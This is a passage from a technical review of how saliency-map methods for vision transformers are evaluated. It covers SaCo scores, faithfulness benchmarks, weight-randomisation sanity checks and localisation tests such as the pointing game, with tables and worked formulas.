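The total is 6 and the differences add up to 10, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6. If every pair counted equally, two right and one wrong would give 0.33. The SaCo score is higher because the map got one pair wrong by only a small margin.

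For a random map, each comparison is equally likely to count for or against the map, so the expected score is zero. A method also gains less from scattering its pixels, because SaCo compares groups within one map and all of that map's groups are scattered.

### The scores on ImageNet

The table gives the average SaCo scores over the three vision transformers, for 5, 10 and 20 groups. Conservative LRP is a version of LRP designed to preserve total relevance in transformers.

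| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
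| Conservative LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Random attribution scored close to zero on all three datasets. Most methods scored clearly above it with ten groups, but LRP and Conservative LRP did not. Generic Attention Explainability scored higher than Transformer Attribution, although it is simpler.

Six of these methods also appear in the 2020 removal test by Chefer and colleagues. SaCo with ten groups ranks them in the same order as the difference between the two removal areas does, except that rollout and Partial LRP swap places. The tests used partly different models, so the agreement is encouraging for both measures. It also suggests that SaCo adds less to a removal test that uses both orders than to one that uses a single order.

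Wu and colleagues used SaCo to find out which parts of an attention-based method help. They started with raw attention from the last layer and added gradients, attention from all layers, or both.

| Layers | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients roughly doubles the score when a saliency map uses only the last layer and raises it by 86% when the map uses all layers. Combining layers raises the score less, by 34% without gradients and 20% with them. Chefer and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion using a different test, cumulative removal, so both tests support adding gradients.

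### Testing SaCo itself

A score of zero for random maps follows from SaCo's definition, so it doesn't show that SaCo ranks real methods correctly. Wu and colleagues also argue that SaCo measures something the four cumulative scores miss. Across individual images, its correlation with those scores was only 0.18 to 0.22, while they had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other. This may be true, but a noisier measure would also correlate weakly with them. A stronger test would degrade a good map in known steps and check whether SaCo recovers the order, as Zheng and colleagues did for F-Fidelity.

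The number of groups matters more than Wu and colleagues' phrase "slight decline" suggests. Going from 5 groups to 20 nearly halves the score of Transformer Attribution and moves ATTCAT from sixth place to second, almost level with Generic Attention Explainability. With 20 groups, each removal affects only 5% of the pixels, so many of the drops must be small, and irrelevant details can easily reverse them. With five groups, one group can combine an object with a large piece of background. Neither choice is obviously right, so a claim that one method beats another should hold for several group counts.

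SaCo also depends on the fill, because it measures drops by replacing parts of the input, as a deletion test does. *Back to the Baseline* found that the fill changes how methods rank in deletion tests. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), which applies SaCo to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video, argues that mean fill keeps the input within the training distribution. That seems doubtful for a flat patch in the middle of a face. The paper also averages the scores in each group instead of adding them, but this doesn't change SaCo, because the groups are equal in size and scaling every score by the same factor has no effect on it.

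Other changes of scale do affect the result. If we square the three saliences in the example, they become 36, 9 and 1. The order and the drops are the same as before, but the score is now

$$\frac{27 + 35 - 8}{27 + 35 + 8} = \frac{54}{70} \approx 0.77$$

With saliences of 6, 1.1 and 1, SaCo rises to 0.98. The map still ranks the second and third groups in the wrong order, but their scores are now almost equal, so the mistake lowers SaCo very little. A method can therefore raise its SaCo by concentrating its scores on its top-ranked group. Multiplying attention by gradients and discarding negative products may have this effect, which could account for part of the improvement that Wu and colleagues found. Replacing every score with its rank before computing SaCo would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

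SaCo is meant to depend partly on the scale of the salience scores, because Wu and colleagues require a larger gap in salience to go with a larger gap in influence. But SaCo uses the size of the gap in salience and ignores the size of the gap in the drops. If the three drops were 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20, the example would still score 0.6, even though the groups would have almost equal influence and the map would badly exaggerate the differences between them.

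SaCo restores each group before removing the next, so it can miss duplicated evidence such as the bicycle's two wheels. Reporting the difference between the two removal orders alongside SaCo would cover this case.

### The August 2026 benchmark

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a larger comparison that uses neither SaCo nor deletion curves. They ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, explaining the predicted class for the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The networks are ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, which compute attention differently or combine it with convolutions. Only ViT-B/16 has a class token and ordinary attention between all patches, so they ran attention rollout and AttnLRP on that network alone. The comparison omits Transformer Attribution and Generic Attention Explainability.

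They measured faithfulness in two ways. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline value and checks whether the sets with higher total scores cause larger drops. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the definition as

$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{Corr}_S\Big(f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S}),\; \sum_{j \in S} M_j\Big)$$

where $S$ is a random set of pixels of a fixed size, $x^{\setminus S}$ is the image with those pixels replaced, $M_j$ is the score of pixel $j$, and the correlation runs over many such sets.

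The averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085 across all the methods and networks. Nishankar and colleagues used a Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether the rankings agree across networks more than chance would explain. For the 11 methods that ran on every network, the p-value was 0.57, so faithfulness correlation did not reliably distinguish them. The measures of localisation, stability and sparseness did rank the methods consistently on the same networks (corrected p-values below 0.001), so eight networks were enough to detect large differences.

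The settings explain much of this failure. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 sets per image, each with 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels (less than 0.5%), or about one pixel per patch. Every set samples the map almost evenly, so the total scores hardly differ between sets. Removing so few scattered pixels also can't change the prediction much.

With only 20 pairs of numbers, chance alone produces sizeable correlations. For unrelated quantities, the standard deviation of the correlation is about

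$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20 - 1}} \approx 0.23$$

Nishankar and colleagues measured a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 in individual scores across images, which is about what it would be if the maps were unrelated to the drops.

Averaging over 1,000 independent images should shrink that noise to about 0.007, but the averages vary more than that. The single random seed may be responsible. If it selects the same 20 sets for every image, an accidental match between those sets and the centre of the photograph, where many maps score highest, will repeat in every image and won't average out. Running the test with other seeds would settle this. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. They used 20 sets instead of 100, the default in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, to keep the computation manageable.

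Earlier work had also found faithfulness correlation unreliable. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) singles it out because noise easily changes its ranking of methods. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) found that, on ResNet-50, the measure's ranking changed with the fill. Iselborn and colleagues found a similar sampling problem with infidelity, a related measure that compares predicted and actual changes in the model's output under random noise. They used 640 samples per explanation to get stable values.

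*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the random pixels with whole patches because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. This seems especially sensible for a vision transformer. Sets of patches would differ more in their total scores than sets of pixels, and removing them would affect the prediction more.

### Faithfulness estimate and attention rollout

The benchmark's other measure, faithfulness estimate, also compares a map's scores with changes in the prediction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) gives its range as −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement. Nishankar and colleagues worked through each image 448 pixels at a time. The table gives some of their results.

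| Method | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | MaxViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.089 | 0.170 | 0.065 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.016 | 0.035 | −0.056 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 0.229 | −0.093 |
| AttnLRP | −0.025 | n/a | n/a |
| SmoothGrad | −0.034 | 0.107 | −0.328 |
| Gradient | −0.050 | 0.138 | 0.307 |
| Attention rollout | −0.120 | n/a | n/a |

The scores are more spread out than those for faithfulness correlation, but several methods' scores change sign between networks. Grad-CAM has the best score of all on ResNet-50 and a negative one on MaxViT-S, a transformer that alternates between local and image-wide attention. The plain gradient has a positive score on every network except ViT-B/16. The Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.011, which rose to 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. Nishankar and colleagues call this inconclusive and suspect that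 eight networks were too few to detect a real difference.

Attention rollout has the lowest score on ViT-B/16, below Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, whereas SaCo ranked it above both. The two Grad-CAM results come from different versions of the method, but those for rollout and Integrated Gradients should be comparable.

The size of the removed groups may explain part of the conflict. Steps of 448 pixels divide an image into 112 groups, far more than the 5 to 20 in SaCo. Rollout's SaCo score fell from 0.34 to 0.20 as the groups became smaller, while Integrated Gradients' score rose slightly. This trend is consistent with a lower rollout score at 112 groups, but it doesn't predict a negative one. The faithfulness tables also have no row for a random map, so it is hard to tell whether rollout's −0.120 is worse than random under these settings.

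Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every score before testing a map, so strong evidence against the class counts the same as strong evidence for it. Suppose three patches have scores of 3, 1 and −2, and removing them lowers the class probability by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 (a rise of 0.2). The correlation between the scores and the drops is 1. Taking absolute values changes the scores to 3, 1 and 2, and the correlation falls to 0.40. This can lower the results of Integrated Gradients, LIME and AttnLRP, but not those of rollout, whose scores are never negative.

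## Which vision transformer methods fail randomisation, and what does failure show?

When random numbers replace a vision transformer's learned weights, its saliency maps should change. Most do, but which methods seem to fail depends on the similarity measure. *Playing the network backward*, which covers the most methods, re-initialised the layers of ViT-B/16 from the output down to the input, then compared the final maps with those from the trained network on 565 ImageNet photographs. It measured similarity by the Spearman correlation of the absolute scores and by the HOG correlation, which compares edges.

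| Method | Spearman correlation | HOG correlation |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-LRP | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| αβ-LRP, tuned for localisation | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| DAVE | 0.178 | 0.323 |
| LRP with the ε-rule | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| AttnLRP | 0.124 | 0.176 |
| Attention rollout | 0.120 | 0.153 |
| LRP with the γ-rule | 0.027 | 0.234 |
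| SmoothGrad | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| Transformer Attribution | −0.175 | 0.150 |

αβ-LRP keeps the most rank structure. It is a form of relevance propagation that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Leaving out biases and the stabiliser, and writing $c_{ij}$ for what input $i$ contributes to neuron $j$, the rule is

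$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{c_{ij}^+}{\sum_k c_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{c_{ij}^-}{\sum_k c_{kj}^-}\right) R_j$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative contributions. The paper uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 12, 4 and −8, which still add up to 8. In attention layers, this version sends relevance through the values only.

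The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Generic Attention Explainability have rank correlations closest to zero. Transformer Attribution's is clearly negative. Unrelated maps should have an average correlation close to zero over 565 photographs, so its maps for the randomised network must tend to give high scores to patches that score low in its maps for the trained network. This may be because scores are higher at the borders of the image for the randomised network and in the centre, where most photographed objects are, for the trained one.

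Multiplying by the image, which keeps outlines visible in Integrated Gradients maps, explains part of the pattern. DAVE and all the forms of LRP also multiply by pixel values. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the three attention-based methods don't, and their rank correlations are all 0.12 or lower. But the γ-rule does multiply by pixel values and its correlation still drops to 0.027, so something else about αβ-LRP must help keep its maps similar after randomisation.

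KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for superpixels. Like LIME, it has a high HOG correlation because the superpixel borders come from the image. On a ResNet-50, both methods scored zero similarity. The randomised network's output no longer depended on the superpixels, so the maps were constant, and the researchers gave constant maps a similarity of zero.

The randomised ViT-B/16 may also have kept some of its learned parameters. According to the appendix, the normalisation layers, position embeddings, class token and the weights that produce queries, keys and values, which make up about a quarter of the network, were left unchanged. But another passage in the appendix says that the procedure used for the maps re-initialised the query, key and value weights too. If those weights were kept, rollout faced an unusually hard test, because learned weights still helped to produce its attention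 matrices.

### Cosines near one on a small medical model

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, tested a much smaller transformer, with two blocks and about 250,000 parameters. It classifies medical images and has no class token or position embeddings. For each method, the study compared 28 pairs of maps from before and after full randomisation, with four pairs from each of seven datasets.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
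|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| The model's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Randomising the weights hardly changes the maps from gradient attention rollout (rollout with gradient-weighted attention) and RISE, as measured by cosine similarity. But the rank correlations between the maps before and after randomisation are slightly negative, and their top patches overlap only slightly more than the 0.10 or so expected by chance.

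A short formula shows how far flat maps can inflate the cosine. Suppose that the scores in both maps vary around their mean by a fraction $v$ of that mean, and that the Pearson correlation between the maps is $r$. Then

$$\cos = \frac{1 + r v^2}{1 + v^2}$$

For unrelated maps, $r = 0$ and the cosine is $1/(1+v^2)$. Scores that vary by 20% of their mean give a cosine of 0.96, about the value for the model's built-in map. Scores that vary by 77% of their mean give 0.63, the value for Integrated Gradients. Differences in flatness alone could therefore account for all the values in the cosine column, even if every method responded equally to the weights.

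Angelakis warns against reading the high cosines in isolation, but describes Integrated Gradients as the most sensitive method on all four measures. The table supports this only for the cosine and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the maps as probability distributions and also depends on how flat they are. Integrated Gradients has the second-highest overlap of top patches, after attention rollout. If the rankings were unrelated and the patches independent, the average overlap over 28 pairs would usually fall between about 0.08 and 0.13, so the overlaps for Integrated Gradients, rollout and Grad-CAM are probably not due to chance.

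This network's design may cause some of that overlap. It has no position embeddings, so it processes identical patches identically, and methods that follow its computation give those patches the same score whatever the weights are. Many medical scans have large black areas, and all the patches in these areas will share one score in the trained network's map and another in the random network's map. The rank correlation could then be positive or negative depending on whether the two maps rank the black areas similarly, even if their scores for the tissue are unrelated.

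### Randomising ten layers

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026) used a milder test. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 on greyscale photographs of pets, then re-initialised ten randomly chosen layers. They scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so a high score means a large change. They used 32 images for each of three training runs.

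| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Feature permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 |
| Gradient | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients along paths from random baselines to the image. Feature permutation swaps a patch with the patch at the same position in other images and measures how much the model's performance drops.

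All five maps changed considerably. Grad-CAM changed least, but its smoothness may partly explain this. If a map has only 20 independent regions, two unrelated maps will have an average absolute correlation of about 0.18, so even a method whose new maps were unrelated to the originals would score about 0.82. Because the score uses the absolute correlation, a completely reversed map also counts as unchanged. Most methods changed less on ViT-L/16 than on ViT-B/16, possibly because ViT-L/16 has twice as many blocks and ten layers are a smaller share of it.

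Grad-CAM's last place may reflect the choice of layer more than the method. The researchers computed Grad-CAM at a normalisation layer after the last attention step, where the gradient is zero for every patch token if the classification head reads only the class token. The map then can't show which patches the class token drew on. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of each image, the distance between the original and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.000 on both transformers. Maps with scores close to zero everywhere would give the same result.

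### When the evidence is a few pictures

Papers on new methods often report this test as a row of heat maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) proposes a way to train classifiers so that their saliency maps stay consistent when an image is rotated or shifted. It shows Grad-ECLIP maps for ViT-B/16 under cascading weight randomisation and reports that they change visibly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) uses one photograph of a sea lion and a convolutional network, VGG16. The animal's overall shape disappears from the map before its edges do, and the paper presents this gradual loss as evidence that the method depends on the learned weights.

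These pictures can show that a map depends at least partly on the model, but not how much of the original ranking is left or how often the same thing would happen with other photographs. With LIME, for example, a viewer who looks at the borders of the superpixels will think the map has stayed the same, while a viewer who looks at their colours may think it has changed completely.

Different similarity measures can give equally conflicting results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 and tested SplitLRP, a method that applies relevance propagation to a network rewritten as the difference of two simpler functions. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own would indicate a large change.

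A change of scale could produce exactly this combination. If randomisation multiplies every score by $c$ and changes nothing else, the rank and HOG correlations stay at 1. Ignoring the small constants in its formula, SSIM becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \left(\frac{2c}{1 + c^2}\right)^2$$

With $c = 0.41$, SSIM is 0.5, but the two maps would look identical once plotting software stretched them to the same colour range. Unless the researchers rescaled the maps before computing SSIM, the low SSIM is no evidence that SplitLRP passed.

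### What randomisation leaves in place

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* argues that a faithful map may have to stay similar after randomisation. It starts from a conflict between two tests on convolutional networks. Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP do worse than plain gradients in the test that randomises the weights, but much better in the test that replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy and measures how the model's score changes. The paper gives two explanations for this conflict.

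One concerns noise. The paper proves that, when the windows of two maps don't vary in opposite directions on average, the expected size of SSIM is lowest for maps with zero covariance. Random noise has that property. A simple case shows why this matters for other correlations too. Suppose that each map is the sum of a pattern from the image, which randomisation doesn't affect, and independent noise. The correlation between the two maps is then

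$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pattern}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pattern}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

With equal variances it is 0.5, and with nine times as much noise variance it is 0.1. The noisier method looks more sensitive to the model, although its pattern is no more responsive to the weights.

The results for ViT-B/16 partly test this explanation. In *Playing the network backward*, slight random noise in the photograph changed the plain gradient map by an average of 92% of its size. Almost any disturbance alters this map, so its near-zero correlation after randomisation is weak evidence that the method tracks the model. Of these methods, αβ-LRP changed least under noise, by 12%, and also stayed most similar after randomisation.

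But sensitivity to noise doesn't fully explain the randomisation results. Under noise, the tuned version of αβ-LRP changed by 49% and SmoothGrad by 47%, yet after randomisation αβ-LRP kept a rank correlation of 0.450, while SmoothGrad's was 0.010. LRP with the γ-rule changed by only 22% under noise, but its correlation after randomisation fell to 0.027, so a method can be both stable under noise and responsive to the weights.

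The other explanation is that the layers below the random ones still limit which pixels can affect the output. Let the network be $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its learned weights and $g$ is the part above it. If $\phi$ does not depend on some pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore score that pixel near zero both before and after $g$ is randomised.

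This can make the correlation high. Suppose an image has 100 patches and $\phi$ ignores 60 of them. Both maps are zero on those 60 and positive on the other 40, but the orders of the 40 are unrelated. The Spearman correlation is still about 0.92, because the same 60 patches rank lowest in both maps.

The paper randomises everything above layer 12 of VGG-16. The LRP maps kept much of their structure, and uniform areas such as grass and the surface of a lake were still marked irrelevant. Large activations also tend to keep contributing strongly when the weights above them are random. In a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer remained correlated. If the model's output has hardly changed, its saliency map shouldn't change much either.

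This explanation is strongest when many layers keep their weights, as in the test with ten random layers on pet photographs. Reporting how far the model's outputs moved would help there. The explanation is much weaker at the end of a full cascade, where the αβ-LRP correlation of 0.454 was measured. By then the patch projection and every layer's MLP are random too, so no trained $\phi$ remains except whatever the query, key and value weights preserve.

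Skip connections also work differently in a vision transformer. They carry each patch token forward, but only attention moves a patch's content to the class token. We therefore can't use the ResNet result to predict how much of the class token's output should survive randomisation, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a transformer.

The tests conflict on ViT-B/16, where αβ-LRP also beats the plain gradient at pixel flipping. This doesn't settle which test is right, because flipping pixels in the order given by a map that mostly traces edges may remove an object sooner than following a noisy gradient map, even if the edge map carries little information about the particular model. Most of the researchers behind the critique helped to invent LRP, which does badly in the test they criticise, but their mathematical points don't depend on that.

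### Is the choice of images to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model. They object to drawing conclusions about a method from tasks in which a trained network and a random one would highlight the same thing anyway. They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on, so the effect of the network on the map gets mixed up with the effect of the images. Their corrected measure averages over several tasks $t$:

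$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network.

They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from the obvious one. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a handwritten digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In a third, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy.

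Guided Backprop, which had failed most clearly in 2018, passed this test. Its maps for the trained networks looked different from its maps for random ones, and in the paired photographs it highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. Plain gradients also passed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to use for choosing between methods.

These examples prove that Guided Backprop depends on the model in some situations, but they don't make it safe for the tasks on which it failed. If a doctor gets the same map of a child's hand from a trained network and a random one, it doesn't help much that the two maps would have differed for a picture of an espresso and a baboon. A researcher who wants to know whether a method is useful for some task has to test it on that task.

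The result also depends on how the network was trained. In the study with pet photographs, Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 had a change score of 0.713 when the network was trained from scratch and 0.994 when training started from ImageNet weights. A pass or fail therefore applies only to a method on a particular trained network.

Tests on vision transformers would benefit from photographs that show two objects side by side. In ordinary ImageNet photographs, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the centre for unrelated reasons. In a paired photograph, a map that follows the learned weights should shift to the object that determines the label. Attention rollout would still produce the same map for every label of a single network, but a network trained to ignore one of the objects should attend to it less.

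### The same map from a different calculation

*Playing the network backward* offers another way to understand an unchanged map. It treats relevance as flowing along paths that start at the class score, pass through one neuron per layer and end at a pixel. A saliency map adds up all the paths that reach the same pixel, so two networks can produce the same map by different routes. In the smallest example, there are two neurons and two patches:

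| Path from the class score | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, then patch A | 0.7 | 0 |
| Neuron 1, then patch B | 0.3 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, then patch A | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neuron 2, then patch B | 0 | 0.3 |

Both maps give 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, although the networks have no path in common. The paper measures this difference by the Hellinger distance. If $\Pi_1(\zeta)$ and $\Pi_2(\zeta)$ are the probabilities of path $\zeta$ in the two networks, the distance is

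$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_1(\zeta)\,\Pi_2(\zeta)}}$$

It is 0 if the path probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no path, as in the table.

On ViT-B/16, the distance rose as soon as the researchers randomised the first layer, then levelled off near 0.96, the average distance between two copies of the network with independent random weights. By this measure, the randomised network's calculation had nothing in common with the trained one's, yet the αβ-LRP maps from the two networks still had a rank correlation of 0.454. The distance also did not predict which maps would change. With the last block randomised, the correlation across images between the distance and the similarity of the maps was between −0.12 and 0.02.

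This shows that a map can lose information about the network that the backward calculation contained. But it is a weaker defence of the method than it sounds, because small differences in each layer can produce a large distance. The overlap between two sets of paths multiplies from layer to layer. If two networks overlap by 0.8 in each of 12 layers, the total overlap is $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$ and the distance is already 0.96. Even on the same trained ViT-B/16, the αβ-LRP paths for two photographs of the same class are 0.79 apart on average.

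The measure also depends on how the neurons are labelled. If the neurons inside a layer were reordered, and the connected weights reordered to match, the network would give the same outputs for every image. But its paths would have different labels, so the distance between the original and reordered networks could be close to 1. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that two networks process images differently.

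Someone using a saliency map sees only the map, not the paths. If they can't tell a trained network from a random one, a difference earlier in the calculation doesn't help them. The paper also says that a map that fails is still inadequate for finding faults in a model. The path distance is more useful to someone developing a method, because it suggests that the information is lost when the paths are added up.

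### Which failures hold up

αβ-LRP on ViT-B/16 has the strongest case against it. Its maps stay more similar than any other method's by rank, and only the two superpixel methods keep more of their edges. Neither noise nor trained lower layers can easily account for this. The failure is still partial. A correlation of 0.454 means that one map predicts roughly a fifth of the variation in the other's ranking ($0.454^2 \approx 0.21$), whereas the Guided Backprop maps of 2018 were almost indistinguishable.

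Both measures may also miss changes of sign, which determined the result for Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network. Missed sign changes may also explain its score of 0.272 on ViT-B/16 and the result for αβ-LRP. A signed correlation would show whether they do.

Gradient attention rollout and RISE appear to fail under cosine similarity but not under rank correlation. KernelSHAP's apparent failure under HOG similarity also mostly disappears under rank correlation, while LIME keeps a moderate rank correlation of 0.248. Attention rollout has a small positive correlation on both ViT-B/16 and the medical model, which is too weak to call a failure without knowing how similar its maps of unrelated images are.

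Of the attention-based methods, Generic Attention Explainability passes the randomisation test most convincingly on ViT-B/16. Its rank correlation after randomisation is as close to zero as the plain gradient's, but slight noise in the photograph changes its map by only 37%, compared with 92% for the gradient, so its response to the weights is less likely to be a side effect of an unstable map.

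## Does a map that matches the object report the model's reasons?

A localisation score depends on both where the map points and what the model used. A map is most misleading when it highlights the object although the model used the background, because it scores well and hides the model's reliance on the background.

| | Map highlights the object | Map highlights the background |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the object | faithful, high score | unfaithful, low score |
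| Model used the background | unfaithful, high score | faithful, low score |

A researcher can't distinguish the two cases in either column using the score alone. To learn anything about the map, they also need to know what the model used, which is unknown for most photographs.

### A vision transformer that relies on the surroundings

Kang and colleagues looked for cases in which ViT-B/16 relies on something other than the labelled object. They compared each patch's influence $\Delta_k$, the drop in the correct class's probability when its token alone is missing, with the boxes that people had drawn for ImageNet. Their main index divides the largest influence outside the box $B$ by the largest inside it:

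$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \notin B} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \in B} \Delta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Kang and colleagues set aside images whose boxes cover more than 160 of the 196 patches. All three versions of the network classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and on these the index averaged 0.64 for the version trained with labels, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. The strongest evidence was therefore usually on the object, but for some classes it was far outside:

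| Class | Trained with labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| Puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, and the networks often inferred the class of such small objects from the rest of the scene. In sports photographs, they tended to rely on the people. When they did, a map with its highest score on the ball would pass the pointing game but misidentify what the model used.

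In other images, the most influential patches covered a watermark. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three networks on mammograms, and in some mammograms the influential patches lay outside the breast, for instance on chest fat. A map that highlighted only breast tissue would have been more reassuring to a doctor.

A high value can result from how the box was drawn rather than from a fault in the model. The box for "space bar" covers only the bar, although the photographs look almost identical to those of the class "typewriter keyboard". For rapeseed, one box covers a few plants and another covers the whole field. Kang and colleagues had no independent labels for spurious cues, and they acknowledge that the index measures reliance on anything outside the annotation.

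The index is also biased when the object is small, because more patches lie outside the box than inside. If the influences of all 196 patches were random, the largest would fall outside a 20-patch box 90% of the time.

A second index, A-TSI, compares average influences and so avoids this bias. It also allows a rough estimate of how a faithful map would score. If a box contains $n$ patches and the average patch outside has $a$ times the influence of the average patch inside, the share of the total influence inside the box is

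$$\frac{n}{n + a\,(196 - n)}$$

The table applies this formula to the network trained with labels, using the average A-TSI for correctly classified images in each size range.

| Patches in the box | A-TSI | Share of influence inside | Share for a flat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 140 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

For a 20-patch object, a map that copied these influences exactly would put less than a quarter of its scores inside the box. A map that put 90% there would score much higher on a localisation test but be less faithful by this measure. The estimate ignores negative influences. It may also understate the object's role, because dropping one patch changes little when neighbouring patches contain the same evidence.

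### High scores at little cost

Nishankar and colleagues show how little a map has to do to score well on boxes. In their benchmark the object's box covers 59% of the image on average, and a random point landed inside it 61% of the time. The exact mask covers only 18%. They ran the pointing game on the boxes and, for the gradient and Grad-CAM families, also measured the share of each map's scores inside the mask. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16:

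| Method | Highest pixel inside the box | Share of scores inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 |

If we rescale each column so that random is 0 and perfect is 1, Grad-CAM falls from 0.82 on boxes to 0.46 on masks. Part of this drop comes from counting the whole map instead of its highest pixel, rather than from replacing boxes with masks. For three other networks, Grad-CAM had a perfect 1.00 on boxes, but only 0.51 to 0.60 of its scores fell inside the mask.

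Even comparison with the random baseline of 0.61 makes the methods look better than they are. Nishankar and colleagues point out that almost any compact map weighted towards the centre will hit these large, central boxes. The benchmark doesn't include a fixed central spot as a control, but one might score close to Grad-CAM's 0.93 without using the model at all.

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately, using a ratio of higher-order derivatives. In the pointing game with boxes, it did worse than a random point, yet it put more than twice the random share of its scores inside the mask and beat the plain gradient there. Nishankar and colleagues attribute its instability to the denominator of that ratio, which can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other. The maps' average sensitivity to slight noise in the photograph was 17.2, compared with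 1.9 for Grad-CAM. An unstable peak lowers the pointing-game score even when much of the rest of the map lies on the object.

KernelSHAP scored highest in the pointing game in *Playing the network backward*, with 0.961 on ViT-B/16, because of how the test counted hits. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in the top superpixel overlapped the object's mask. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from that superpixel, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had scored 0.855.

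Kang and colleagues tested whether the patches Grad-CAM ranks highest matter to the prediction. On the ViT-B/16 trained with labels, dropping Grad-CAM's top 20 patches lowered the correct class's probability by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for the 20 patches with the highest token influence. Token influence has an advantage because it is computed by dropping tokens, but the gap shows that Grad-CAM misses many patches that matter more than the ones it ranks highest.

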